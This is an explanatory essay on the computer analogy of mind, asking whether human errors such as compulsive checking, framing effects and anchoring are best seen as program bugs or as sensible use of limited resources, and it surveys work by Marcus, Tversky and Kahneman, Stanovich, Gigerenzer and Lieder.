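# Is human behaviour best modelled as a program with bugs? The machine analogy for mind and its limits

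## What it means to call a mind a program and an error a bug

The computer analogy of mind is the idea that human thought and behaviour work like a program running on the hardware of the brain. It developed alongside the first digital computers in the 1950s. A popular extension treats errors, bad habits and irrational choices as bugs, or faults, in a program that evolution or upbringing wrote. Some psychologists, philosophers, biologists and economists use versions of this analogy, while others in each field think it badly misleading.

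Take an ordinary case. A woman locks her front door, walks to her car, and goes back to try the handle. She does this four times before she drives off, and on the fourth trip she knows perfectly well that she has already tried it three times. Plenty of people do something like this. The survey figures in *What Checkers Actually Check* (2012) put checking at about 15% of the general population, and at 50–80% of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition of intrusive thoughts and of acts that the patient feels driven to repeat. A programmer watching her would probably think of a loop that never exits. But anyone who describes her that way has made three claims at once:

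- something like a program produces her behaviour;
- some of that behaviour is faulty;
- a program with faults is the best way to model a person.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a lift controller can run a program without any fault, and a heart can fail without running a program. Even if a faulty program runs in the woman's brain, it may be more useful for most purposes to treat her as a worried person whose neighbour was burgled last week.

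Which model is best also depends on its purpose. For predicting whether she will go back tomorrow, a tally of last month's mornings may do as well as any theory of her mind. Explaining why she goes back requires describing the process that sends her there, which a good predictor need not do. In *How to Explain Behavior?*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the name "as-if" theories for models that work out the optimal solution to a problem without describing how anybody's mind arrives at it. A therapist needs to know what to change. Calling the error a "bug" is a bolder claim in therapy than in prediction or explanation, because it places the fault in the instructions and so implies that someone should edit them, when the trouble might lie in her memory, her beliefs or her neighbourhood.

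### Programs, specifications, bugs and slips

A program is a set of instructions or rules that fixes what a system does in each situation it can meet. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, uses the example of a lift that serves two floors and has four buttons (open, close, up, down). The lift has four possible states, since it can be on either floor with its door open or shut. Its program is a table of 4 × 4 = 16 entries, one for each pairing of a state with a button, or in symbols a function

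$$\delta(s, i) = s^*$$

where *s* is the present state, *i* the input and *s\** the state that comes next. One entry takes "door shut, first floor" and "up" to "door shut, second floor". On Rescorla's account a physical thing runs a program just in case the program describes it accurately, and that covers buttons nobody has pressed yet. The lift has to be such that it *would* make each move if the occasion arose.

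Rescorla also points out that engineers use such tables as blueprints, while psychologists use them as hypotheses. If the lift doesn't match its table, the engineer repairs the lift, but if the woman at the door doesn't match hers, the psychologist has to revise the table. A program offered purely as a theory of a person therefore can't be used to show that the person has made an error, because an accurate table would include whatever she does.

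A system can be in error only relative to a specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that filters out nuisance calls. Its specification might require the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update the list every few days, check each incoming call against it and block any matches. The philosopher Raymond Turner says this is a specification because people have given it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Nobody wrote a specification for human beings, and some philosophers conclude that nothing a person does can be a bug in the strict sense.

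A bug is a fault in a program's instructions that gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. If an app's code skips the last number on its list of blocked numbers, that caller will get through every time. Psychologists use the term in much the same sense. John Seely Brown and Kurt VanLehn, two researchers at Xerox who studied children's subtraction, used "bug" for a precisely defined faulty variant of a correct procedure, such as borrowing in every column whether or not the sum requires it. Their *Repair Theory* (1980) treats the claim that a child has a particular bug as a prediction of which problems on a test the child will get wrong and what digits the wrong answers will contain.

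Slips are different. A slip is an unsystematic error in carrying out a procedure that the person knows correctly. The psychologist Donald Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined it as doing something one did not intend, and gave the example of setting out from the university for the fish shop, following the usual road, missing the turn and arriving home "fishless". He knew the way. On another evening, with the same road and the same errand, he might well have come back with fish. (Computer scientists sometimes use "slip" for a flaw in written code, which is another thing altogether.)

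In a hardware failure, the instructions are correct but the machinery that should carry them out breaks, as when the lift's motor burns out. Malfunction is the broadest term and covers any failure of a machine, organ or mind to do what it is supposed to do.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made a closely related distinction when he answered the complaint that machines, unlike people, cannot make mistakes. He thought the complaint confused "errors of functioning" with "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed. Abstract machines, which are mathematical objects, cannot have such faults by definition, and this is the only sense in which machines never err. An error of conclusion can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the output. A machine in perfect working order can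 still make this kind of error, for example by typing "0 = 1".

Turing's other example is more useful for thinking about people. He imagined a machine that draws general conclusions from observed cases, and noted that any such method must sometimes lead to a false result. Nothing in this machine is broken, and its instructions may be as good as they can be for that job. So a false belief or a bad outcome does not by itself show that there is a bug.

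The woman who returns to the door means to do so, so her return is not a slip. Suppose she follows the rule "if unsure, check". The rule seems sensible, and the checking would stop by itself if it made people surer, but apparently it makes them less sure. When the psychologists van den Hout and Kindt had healthy volunteers check something repeatedly, the volunteers' memories of it became less vivid and less detailed, and they trusted those memories less. In a later experiment, *The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* (2024), people repeatedly checked parts of their own bodies. Their memory of what they had checked stayed accurate, but their confidence in it fell. Calling the woman's behaviour a bug doesn't settle whether the fault is in the rule, which sets no limit on the number of checks, or in the sense of certainty that feeds it.

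The error could also be in a belief. Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, simulated people cooking for guests who must decide at each step whether to cook, wash their hands or check whether their hands are clean. All the simulated cooks chose sensibly given their beliefs, but many had false beliefs. The clearest difference between 5,000 who washed or checked compulsively and 5,000 who did not was that the compulsive ones underestimated the chance that washing works, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.04 for the others. If real compulsions are like this, the decision procedure is fine and one of its inputs is wrong. But this is a simulation, and it concerns hands rather than locks, so it shows only that such a belief would be enough to produce the behaviour.

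Recent work with patients suggests something closer to a fault in the procedure. Geana, Boisseau and colleagues (2026), in *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty from Local Goals to Global Goals*, had 20 patients and a similar number of healthy volunteers play a shooting game in which each round gave a clue to the location of a final, more valuable target. Within a round, patients learned where to aim as the volunteers did. Only the volunteers showed signs of carrying that knowledge over to the final target, and the patients seldom chose to leave a round early. The sample is small, but the study shows how three research groups can look at similar behaviour and locate the problem in three different places, only some of which a programmer would call a bug.

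### Levels, stances and causal roles

Part of the difficulty is that the same system can be described in several ways at once. The vision scientist David Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, distinguished three levels of description, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level is what the device computes and why. The register adds because our ideas about fair billing, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods makes no difference, turn out to define addition. The middle level is how the device represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. The bottom level is the physical material. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register in very different material. In this scheme a bug belongs to the middle level, and the top level serves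 as the specification. Marr also noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways under pressure, which is why psychologists are so interested in errors as evidence about the procedure.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict what a system, such as a chess computer, will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, we predict from how it is built to work, assuming that every part does its job. From the *intentional stance*, we ascribe information and goals to it, as if they were beliefs and desires, and ask what the most rational move would be. Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, except in things designed to fail. Bugs complicate this, because a person can predict a bug's effects by reading the code, though not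 by knowing only what the code is for. He thought the choice of stance was pragmatic, with the intentional stance best for an opponent, the design stance for someone redesigning the computer and the physical stance for someone repairing it. With people, we start by assuming rationality and are slow to give that assumption up. A neighbour who sees the woman go back to her door first supposes that she has forgotten something, and starts looking for a mechanism only after many such mornings.

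Functionalism holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material realises it. Ned Block's *What Is Functionalism?* (2007) gives the example of pain, which might be the state that tissue damage tends to cause, and that in turn tends to cause a wish to be rid of it and movements away from the source of the damage. The simplest version of functionalism describes the mind with a table of states and the transitions between them. Block illustrates this with a Coke machine that has two internal states and moves from one to the other when it receives a nickel. Each state is defined only by its relations to coins, drinks and the other state. If functionalism is true, a program description could in principle capture what a belief or a pain *is*. Critics object that something could play the causal role of pain without anyone feeling pain, but even if they are right, program descriptions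 might still explain a good deal of behaviour. Block separates functionalism about the nature of the mind from the more modest practice of explaining psychological abilities as one would explain a computer's, and much of cognitive science needs only the modest practice.

### Where the analogy came from

People compared minds with machines long before there were programs. In the seventeenth century, Descartes described the nerves as pipes for a fine fluid and likened them to the waterworks that moved statues in royal gardens. In the 1890s, the statistician Karl Pearson compared the brain with a telephone exchange. The notion of evolution as a programmer comes from biology, where in 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, and separately Ernst Mayr, wrote of a program in the genes.

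The modern version owes most to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace its history in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, partly from Simon's letters. Simon learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and later that summer began to think of humans and computers alike as systems that manipulate symbols. He and Newell then wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of theorems by trial and error, guided by rules of thumb such as choosing a step that narrows the gap between the present state and the goal. They first tried it out on people, with Simon's wife, children and some graduate students each playing one subroutine. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about them. That did not happen, but he never softened the underlying claim. He told Gigerenzer and Goldstein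 that he did not regard mind-as-computer as a metaphor, and that he considered a program that simulates thought to be a theory with the same standing as equations in physics.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein see this as part of a general pattern, which they call the tools-to-theories heuristic. Scientists who use a new tool every day come to model their subject on it, and their colleagues accept the model once they use the tool too. Their evidence for the second claim is rather good. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was sympathetic to the new psychology and owned a computer, yet by 1969 it had run no simulations of thinking on it. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely adopted the computer model of mind only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon agreed with most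 of this but thought it one-sided, since only people who were already wondering how humans process information could have seen the computer that way.

The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true, and plenty of good physics began with a machine. But the history is a reason to check which features of the theory came from studying people and which came from the computer. Simon acknowledged that because computers work serially, one step after another, it had been "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". The word "bug" also came from computing. Brown and VanLehn's group set out to combine the tools of computer science with the modelling of cognition, and its software for diagnosing schoolchildren's subtraction errors was called BUGGY and DEBUGGY.

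## The view that the mind is a program with faults

In the 1870s Thomas Edison used the word "bugs" for the "little faults and difficulties" in his inventions. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano opens his book *Brain Bugs* (2011) with that remark before applying the word to people. He means the comparison fairly literally, calling the brain "an incomprehensibly complex biological computer" that is "inherently well suited for some tasks, but ill suited for others", and bad at telling which are which. According to The Marginalian's review of the book, he traces the bugs to three sources: the priority evolution gave to survival and reproduction, the clumsy way it built the brain, and an environment that now changes faster than genes can adapt.

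### The argument from clumsy construction

In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus bases nearly all of his argument on the mind's clumsiness. A kluge is engineers' slang for a solution that is "clumsy and inelegant, but it gets the job done", as he put it in *Present imperfect*, in Scientific American. His argument has four steps.

1. Natural selection can only modify what already exists. A lineage is like a climber who may only step upwards, and who therefore ends on top of whichever hill was nearest, even if a higher one stands across the valley.
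2. A process like that leaves workarounds. The human retina sits backwards in the eye, the human spine would suit an animal on four legs, and in the mind a fairly recent system for deliberate thought sits on top of much older reflexes.
3. People's errors are systematic. Different people make the same ones in the same circumstances, and a psychologist can predict them.
4. So the errors come from the design that people share, and are not noise.

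Near the end of the book, Marcus lists what he calls "bugs in our cognitive makeup", including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it), confirmation bias, framing, weak self-control, false memories, absent-mindedness and vulnerability to mental disorder.

Marcus's clearest example is memory. A computer gives each item an address and uses it to fetch the item directly, which Marcus calls "postal-code memory". People retrieve memories by context, when something in the present resembles something in the past. According to Inlander's review of the book, evolution favoured this because a man in a forest who saw claws and heard a growl needed to run, and needed no exact record of earlier bears. The drawback is that memories with the same cues are hard to tell apart. The woman who keeps going back to her front door has locked it thousands of times, with the same key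 and in the same light, so she has almost nothing to distinguish her memory of doing it today from her memory of doing it yesterday. If each memory had an address, she could retrieve today's directly. Marcus writes that postal-code memory "would have been terrifically useful for us", but that evolution never reached it.

Perfect memory might not have been so useful. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* (2026), a critical review, points out that perfect storage takes space and that a bigger store takes longer to search. Perfect memory may also hinder learning. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman tried to teach grammatical relationships to a neural network with an extensive memory, and it failed to pick up the core concepts. A second network, which at first forgot everything after a few words, learned the basic rules, and after Elman enlarged its memory it mastered more of the grammar than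 the first.

The reviewer accepts that evolution leaves kluges but objects that Marcus goes too quickly from "this produces errors" to "this is a kluge", when an apparent flaw might also be an adaptation, a trade-off, or a strategy that used to work and no longer does. The objection seems right. The hill-climbing argument makes it very likely that the mind contains some kluges, but it can't show that any particular error is one, and Marcus seldom traces the evolutionary path that would show it. Several experiments he relied on have also failed to replicate, including one in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age, though the reviewer thinks Marcus could easily find others to make the same point.

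The claim that the errors are not noise has better support. In *Who Is Rational?* (1999), the psychologist Keith Stanovich examined the usual explanations for why people do badly in reasoning experiments: a momentary lapse, a task beyond human capacity, the wrong standard applied by the experimenter, or a misunderstanding of the question. He found that each explained some of the gap between what people did and what the standard required, but that a good part of the gap remained. He also found that some people are reliably more prone to these errors than others. This is a difficulty for the idea that everyone shares one faulty design, and it is one reason Stanovich attributes much of the error to what people have or haven't learned.

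### One problem, two answers

Most of the errors on Marcus's list are errors only by some outside standard, and people can always dispute that standard. The best evidence for the bug model avoids this problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people and had to choose between two programmes. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A.

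Another 155 students read the same story with different options. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble over the sure option.

If 400 of 600 people die, 200 survive, so C is equivalent to A, and D to B. Each student saw only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But unless the two groups happened to differ a lot, a gap of 50 percentage points means that at least half the students would have answered differently if they had received the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

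Their explanation, prospect theory, has the precision that a programmer would want from a bug report. A person first settles on a neutral reference point, and then values each outcome as a gain or a loss from there. The value *v* of extra gains tails off, and so does the pain of extra losses, which gives

$$v(200) > \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(600) \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(-400) < \tfrac{2}{3}\,v(-600)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the size of a gain or loss in value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 for sure is then worth about 14.1, against 8.2 for the gamble. Losing 400 for sure is worth −20, against −16.3 for the gamble. The sure option therefore has the higher value in the first version and the lower value in the second. The full theory also weights probabilities nonlinearly, which pushes choices in the same direction. The reversal requires both a curved value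 function and a reference point that shifts with the wording of the question.

The framing effect looks more like a bug than most biases do, because calling it an error requires only that people give the same answer to the same problem. The experiment assumes no particular view about lives or risk, so people may prefer either the sure programme or the gamble. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) counts this principle, known as description invariance, among the least controversial in the theory of rational choice. It is about as close as anyone has come to a specification for human beings that nearly everybody would accept. Calling the conjunction fallacy an error, when people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, requires holding them to probability theory and being sure that they meant "probable" in its sense.

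Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman suggests that people will choose a pair of bets that is worse in every case than another pair on offer. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain with the risky loss, and only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. The popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When the experimenters showed these totals to 86 other people, all 86 chose the better pair. A version of the first experiment with real money gave similar results.

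Tversky and Kahneman compared such faults in judgement to the effects of perspective on vision. The relative heights of two neighbouring mountains should not change as a walker moves, yet a nearer peak can look taller than a higher one behind it. They later wrote of "cognitive illusions", and the comparison greatly helped the bug model, because a working visual system produces illusions and even sensible people see them. But it also helps the critics, because nobody concludes from the mountain illusion that the eye is defective.

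### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

An obvious objection is that the two versions gave the students different problems. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, observes that in ordinary speech a number often sets a minimum. Someone who says "I have £20" to a friend at the bar may well have £25. If "200 people will be saved" means *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" means *at least* 400, then Program A is better than Program C, and choosing A in one version and D in the other may be sensible.

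Mandel asked people how they understood the number in the sure option of a variant with 600 people at risk in a war-torn region, and 64% took it to mean "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among people who read it as "at least". When he spelled out the sure options in full (200 people will be saved and 400 will not; 400 will die and 200 will not), most people read the numbers as exact, and the wording no longer affected their choices.

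If Mandel is right, the most famous bug in the literature is a misunderstanding between experimenter and subject. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson thought the criticism important, so in *Exactly* (2013) they repeated an earlier experiment in which Mandel had put the word "exactly" in front of the numbers. They used about 98 people per condition, compared with his 38 or so, and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" included. Mandel's own data had shown a smaller effect with the word than without it, but the difference was well within chance. Simmons and Nelson also reported that their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs the experiment with "exactly" on his classes every year and has always found the effect.

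| Who ran it | Wording | Chose the sure option when told of lives saved | Chose the sure option when told of lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | original | 72% | 22% |
| Mandel | original | 58% | 26% |
| Mandel | with "exactly" | 59% | 43% |
| Simonsohn's classes (250 students over two years) | with "exactly" | 63% | 25% |

That rules out "at least" readings as an explanation of the whole effect. Mandel also found that the effect vanishes when the options are complete, and several other experiments agree with him. Yet this result fits the bug model too. When an option gives both the survivors and the dead, the reader doesn't have to subtract, just as Tversky and Kahneman's 86 people didn't have to add, and in both cases the error went away. Critics of the model think the subjects finally have enough information, while defenders think the complete wording works around a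 fault that is still there, and the data don't really decide between them.

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) finds that the framing effect is robust across hundreds of studies. Changes in the task alter its size but don't eliminate it. Kühberger also notes that about a quarter of participants don't go along with the majority in either version, which researchers tend to overlook and prospect theory doesn't explain. The pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 is not universal. In *Education and Decision-Making* (2017), a Chinese study with 6,000 lives at stake, 58% of the 191 people who read about lives saved chose the gamble, whereas most of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the safe option. Framing is a strong and repeatable tendency, but not a bug in the strict sense.

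### Diagnosis and repair

If errors are bugs, people should be able to find and fix them. Stanovich has developed this idea furthest, using the term "mindware", which he took from the psychologist David Perkins. It means the rules, knowledge, procedures and strategies that a person can retrieve from memory to solve problems and make decisions, and Perkins chose the word to stress the likeness to software. *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (Visser, 2009) covers the three ways in which Stanovich thinks rationality fails. People may rely on a quick automatic response when they should stop and think. They may have a "mindware gap", meaning they never learned the tool they need, such as how to allow for the rarity of a disease when a test comes back positive. Or they may have picked up "contaminated mindware", meaning beliefs and rules that harm them and are hard to shift. *A Taxonomy of Bias*,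 a summary of his scheme, gives the example of a belief that blind faith is a virtue, which rules out the checking that would remove it.

Only the contaminated kind is strictly a bug, since a gap is a missing program. The framing effect belongs with the quick responses. In *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, an essay for the website Big Questions Online, Stanovich calls people "cognitive misers" who accept a problem as it is presented and don't restate it. The categories blur in practice, as he admits to Visser, because people usually override a quick response with something they have learned, and a half-learned rule may be too weak to do it.

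Different faults call for different remedies. Gaps are the easiest to fix by teaching, and Stanovich is optimistic about simple habits such as telling oneself to "think of the opposite". Sometimes it is easier to change people's surroundings. His example is a savings scheme in which employees promise part of their future pay rises to their pension, so their pay never goes down and the saving never feels like a loss. The scheme makes use of people's sensitivity to wording without removing it.

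The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, turned the metaphor into an exercise. In *Building a Bugs List prompts*, part of the handbook that Duncan Sabien wrote for its workshops, participants spend 15 to 25 minutes writing down every "bug" and "feature request" in their own lives. To find more, they imagine a genie who will fix everything on the list and then permanently freeze their personality. In another prompt, they imagine a parent or old friend who reads the list over their shoulder and is sure that something is missing. Typical entries, according to *A Taxonomy of Bugs (Lists)* (2025), are going to bed too late, eating out too often and putting off important emails.

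A bug here is anything in your life that you would like to be different. This definition supplies the missing specification, because you write it yourself, but it drops the idea that the fault is in the instructions. The 2025 post, which draws on work with such lists in therapy and at rationality camps, partly restores that idea by tracing entries to "bug generators": ignorance, habits, bad ways of framing a situation, emotional hang-ups and trauma, roughly in order of difficulty. Someone who never asks for a raise, lets colleagues talk over them and apologises when they have done nothing wrong may have one problem, a reluctance to assert their own needs. Other entries have no psychological cause. Someone who is always exhausted and short with their partner may simply be working 60 hours a week at a job they hate.

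Trying to fix a bug can also make things worse. David Wood, who helped build the Psion Series 3a, a handheld computer of the 1990s, discusses Marcus's list of bugs in *Fixing bugs in minds and bugs in societies*, a 2013 post on his blog, dw2. His team had already sent the finished software to Japan when two of them noticed that an alarm could fail to ring if the user had changed the time of a repeating appointment. The engineer who had written the code found a fix, the best people on the team spent 24 hours reviewing it, and they sent out the new version, which made the alarms much worse. Tens of thousands of chips were wasted, and the team put the old code back. No customer ever reported the original fault, which the team fixed correctly several months later. They had the source code and the help of the engineer who wrote it, and nobody has either for the mind. Wood still thinks that people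 should try to fix their own bugs, with a good deal of caution and experiment.

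## The view that apparent faults are good use of limited means

Many of the errors on Marcus's list may be side effects of good rules, in which case anyone who "fixed" the errors would end up worse off. Three lines of research develop this idea. Researchers on ecological rationality, led by Gigerenzer and the cognitive scientist Peter Todd, have found that heuristics, quick rules of thumb that ignore part of the available information, can beat fuller calculations in the right surroundings. According to error management theory, making many minor mistakes can be worthwhile if it prevents a few serious ones. Resource rationality, a younger approach associated with the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires.

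### How ignoring information can help

A baseball fielder who has to stand still and predict where a fly ball will land does very badly, but he doesn't need to know this to catch it. He watches the ball and adjusts his running speed so that its angle in his view stays constant, which takes him to the right spot. *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, 2014), which is otherwise rather critical, retells this example and adds that most fielders don't know they are following the rule. The fielder's poor predictions would look like bugs in a program for solving equations of motion, but he catches the ball without doing any calculations.

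In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) judges a rule by whether it works in the world and gives much less weight to internal consistency. He takes from Simon the image of a pair of scissors, with the mind as one blade and the environment as the other. He also argues that the usual standard of rational choice, maximising expected utility, applies to fewer situations than its users admit. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory its axioms, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it where unforeseen things can happen or where nobody can compute the answer, as in chess. In such cases there is no calculated optimum, so failing to reach one can't be evidence of a fault.

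Statistics offers a reason why simple rules can do better than complicated ones. A rule for predicting new cases from old ones can go wrong in two ways. It may be too crude to capture the real pattern, so that its predictions are off on average (bias). Or it may follow the old cases so closely that its predictions swing about with whichever cases happened to come up (variance). If we measure error by squaring the miss,

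$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

where noise is the part that no rule could predict.

Suppose a café gets an average of 52 customers on rainy Mondays, with a standard deviation of 6. The owner always predicts 50, so her bias is 2, her variance is zero, and her expected squared error, leaving out the noise, is 4. Her assistant predicts the number from the last rainy Monday, which gives him no bias but a variance of 36. If he averages *n* rainy Mondays instead, his variance falls to 36/*n*, so he needs at least ten of them to predict better than the owner, who ignores past customer numbers.

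Take-the-best is a heuristic that benefits from this. Suppose you have to say which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. You go through the available cues, such as attendance or average test scores, starting with the one that has been the best guide in the past. You decide on the first cue that separates the two schools and ignore the rest. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, weighs all the cues together. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two methods on 20 real data sets, on subjects from school dropout to the fertility of fish. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

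| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the old cases better than take-the-best but predicted new ones worse, which is a sign of too much variance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein wrote that they "could not believe" their first results with take-the-best. But the margin is only three points, and regression should catch up with enough data. The contest also shows only that the rule works well, not how often people use it.

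Even plain ignorance can be useful. With the recognition heuristic, a person who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. Suppose that two people face every possible pair from a list of 100 cities. One has heard of them all and picks the larger city 60% of the time. The other has heard of only 50, and is no better than the first when she knows both names. When she knows one she picks it, and is right 80% of the time. When she knows neither she tosses a coin. One name is familiar in 50.5% of the pairs, both in 24.7% and neither in 24.7%, so her score is

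$$0.505 \times 0.80 + 0.247 \times 0.60 + 0.247 \times 0.50 \approx 0.68$$

She beats the better-informed player by eight points. Her method depends on recognition being a better guide than knowledge, and it stops working when somebody manipulates recognition. Boudry and colleagues mention advertisers, who spend money on making a brand familiar instead of improving the product. They also mention an experiment in which people read a list of unknown names and a day later thought the names were famous.

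### Cheap errors and expensive errors

Some rules produce a great many errors and are still the best available. The evolutionary psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle and the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse have each used this point to explain human biases. The argument takes a few lines of algebra. An animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it runs and there was no predator, it pays *F*, the cost of a false alarm. If it stays and there was one, it pays *M*, the cost of a miss. When the probability of a predator is *p*, running costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and staying costs *pM*. Running is cheaper when

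$$(1-p)F < pM, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Let *F* be 1 and *M* be 99. The threshold is then 1/100, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. Now suppose that it hears 100 rustles and that predators cause five of them. If it always runs, it pays for 95 false alarms, a total of 95. If it never runs, it pays for five misses, a total of 495. Always running is by far the better policy, although 19 out of every 20 alarms are false. A naturalist who followed the animal about with a notebook would see it flee from nothing nearly every time, and might well put this down as a bug. (The sum assumes that running always works and costs nothing extra when the predator is real. If running costs 1 every time, the total rises from 95 to 100 and the conclusion is the same.)

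Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive rationality*, sort the evidence of bias into three groups: heuristics, error management, and artefacts of badly designed experiments. Under error management they list the tendencies of men to overestimate women's sexual interest and of people to hear a sound growing louder as changing more than one that is fading. They accept that some flaws are genuine, such as the backwards retina, but expect these to be rare or minor. This is a judgement about how evolution usually turns out, and Marcus reaches the opposite one from much the same biology.

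The rule can also show when a bias has gone too far. If a burglary is 10,000 times as bad for the woman at her front door as a trip back from the car, she should go back whenever the chance of a burglary through an unlocked door is above about one in 10,000. On a distracted morning it might be, so the first trip makes sense. But by the time she has tried the handle three times, the chance must be far below the threshold. Error management can't justify the fourth trip unless her rule relies on how unsure she feels, and repeated checking seems to make that feeling worse.

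### Thinking as a cost

Resource rationality generalises from the costs of mistakes to the costs of avoiding them. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a person as the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of the time and mental resources used}]$$

where the choice is among the heuristics that a human brain can actually run. This differs from the classical standard, which has only the first term and allows any calculation at all. Lieder and Griffiths don't suppose that anybody works out this sum before deciding what to have for lunch. In their view evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved the problem already, and what people carry around is the solution, often a simple rule.

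The main example is anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it stopped on, and then asked for an estimate. People who saw a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) asks whether they do stop too soon.

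In the model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to the current estimate. If the change makes the estimate more plausible, given what the person knows, the person accepts it. If the change makes it less plausible, the person accepts it only some of the time. After enough steps the influence of the anchor disappears. But every step takes time, and each step removes a smaller amount of error than the one before. After *t* steps, the bias that remains is at most

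$$(a - x)\,r^{t}$$

where *a* is the anchor, *x* the correct value and *r* a number between 0 and 1. The best moment to stop is when the error and the time spent add up to the smallest total.

Asked for the boiling point of water on top of Mount Everest, many people start from 100 °C and adjust downwards. The right answer is about 70, so they start 30 degrees out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step of adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and that a step is worth the effort only if it removes at least two degrees. The first five steps remove 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 and 2.5 degrees, and a sixth would remove just under 2, so the person stops after five and says "80". This answer is wrong in the direction of the anchor, but further adjustment would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth. If accuracy mattered four times as much, a step would be worth taking for half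 a degree, and the same person would take twelve steps and say "72".

The model predicts that anchoring should shrink when errors carry a larger penalty and grow when time does. Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* by asking participants to predict when a passenger would get on a bus. Participants saw a timetable, ten previous departures and the time at which the passenger reached the stop. Depending on the round, they lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both or neither. The experimenters measured how far people moved from their starting guess towards the right answer. Among the 24 people who understood the task, the time penalty cut the adjustment from 50.7% of the distance to 31.0%, and the error penalty raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%.

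In a second experiment, with 43 usable participants, the researchers supplied the anchor by first asking whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. The adjustments were smaller but followed the same pattern, rising from 24.5% when only time was penalised to 44.4% when only errors were. The changes matter more than the levels, because the delays were partly random and even a perfect forecaster would have appeared to adjust by less than 100%. The researchers add that with only two settings for each penalty, they can't tell whether people fine-tune their effort or just switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

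Evidence from high real stakes supports the theory less well. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that tested four well-known biases, anchoring among them. The top prizes were 100 times the normal laboratory payment, more than a month's income. Students who could win them took 40% longer over their answers but did only slightly better or no better. A resource-rational person would spend the extra time, but under the adjustment model it should also have made their answers much more accurate, and it didn't.

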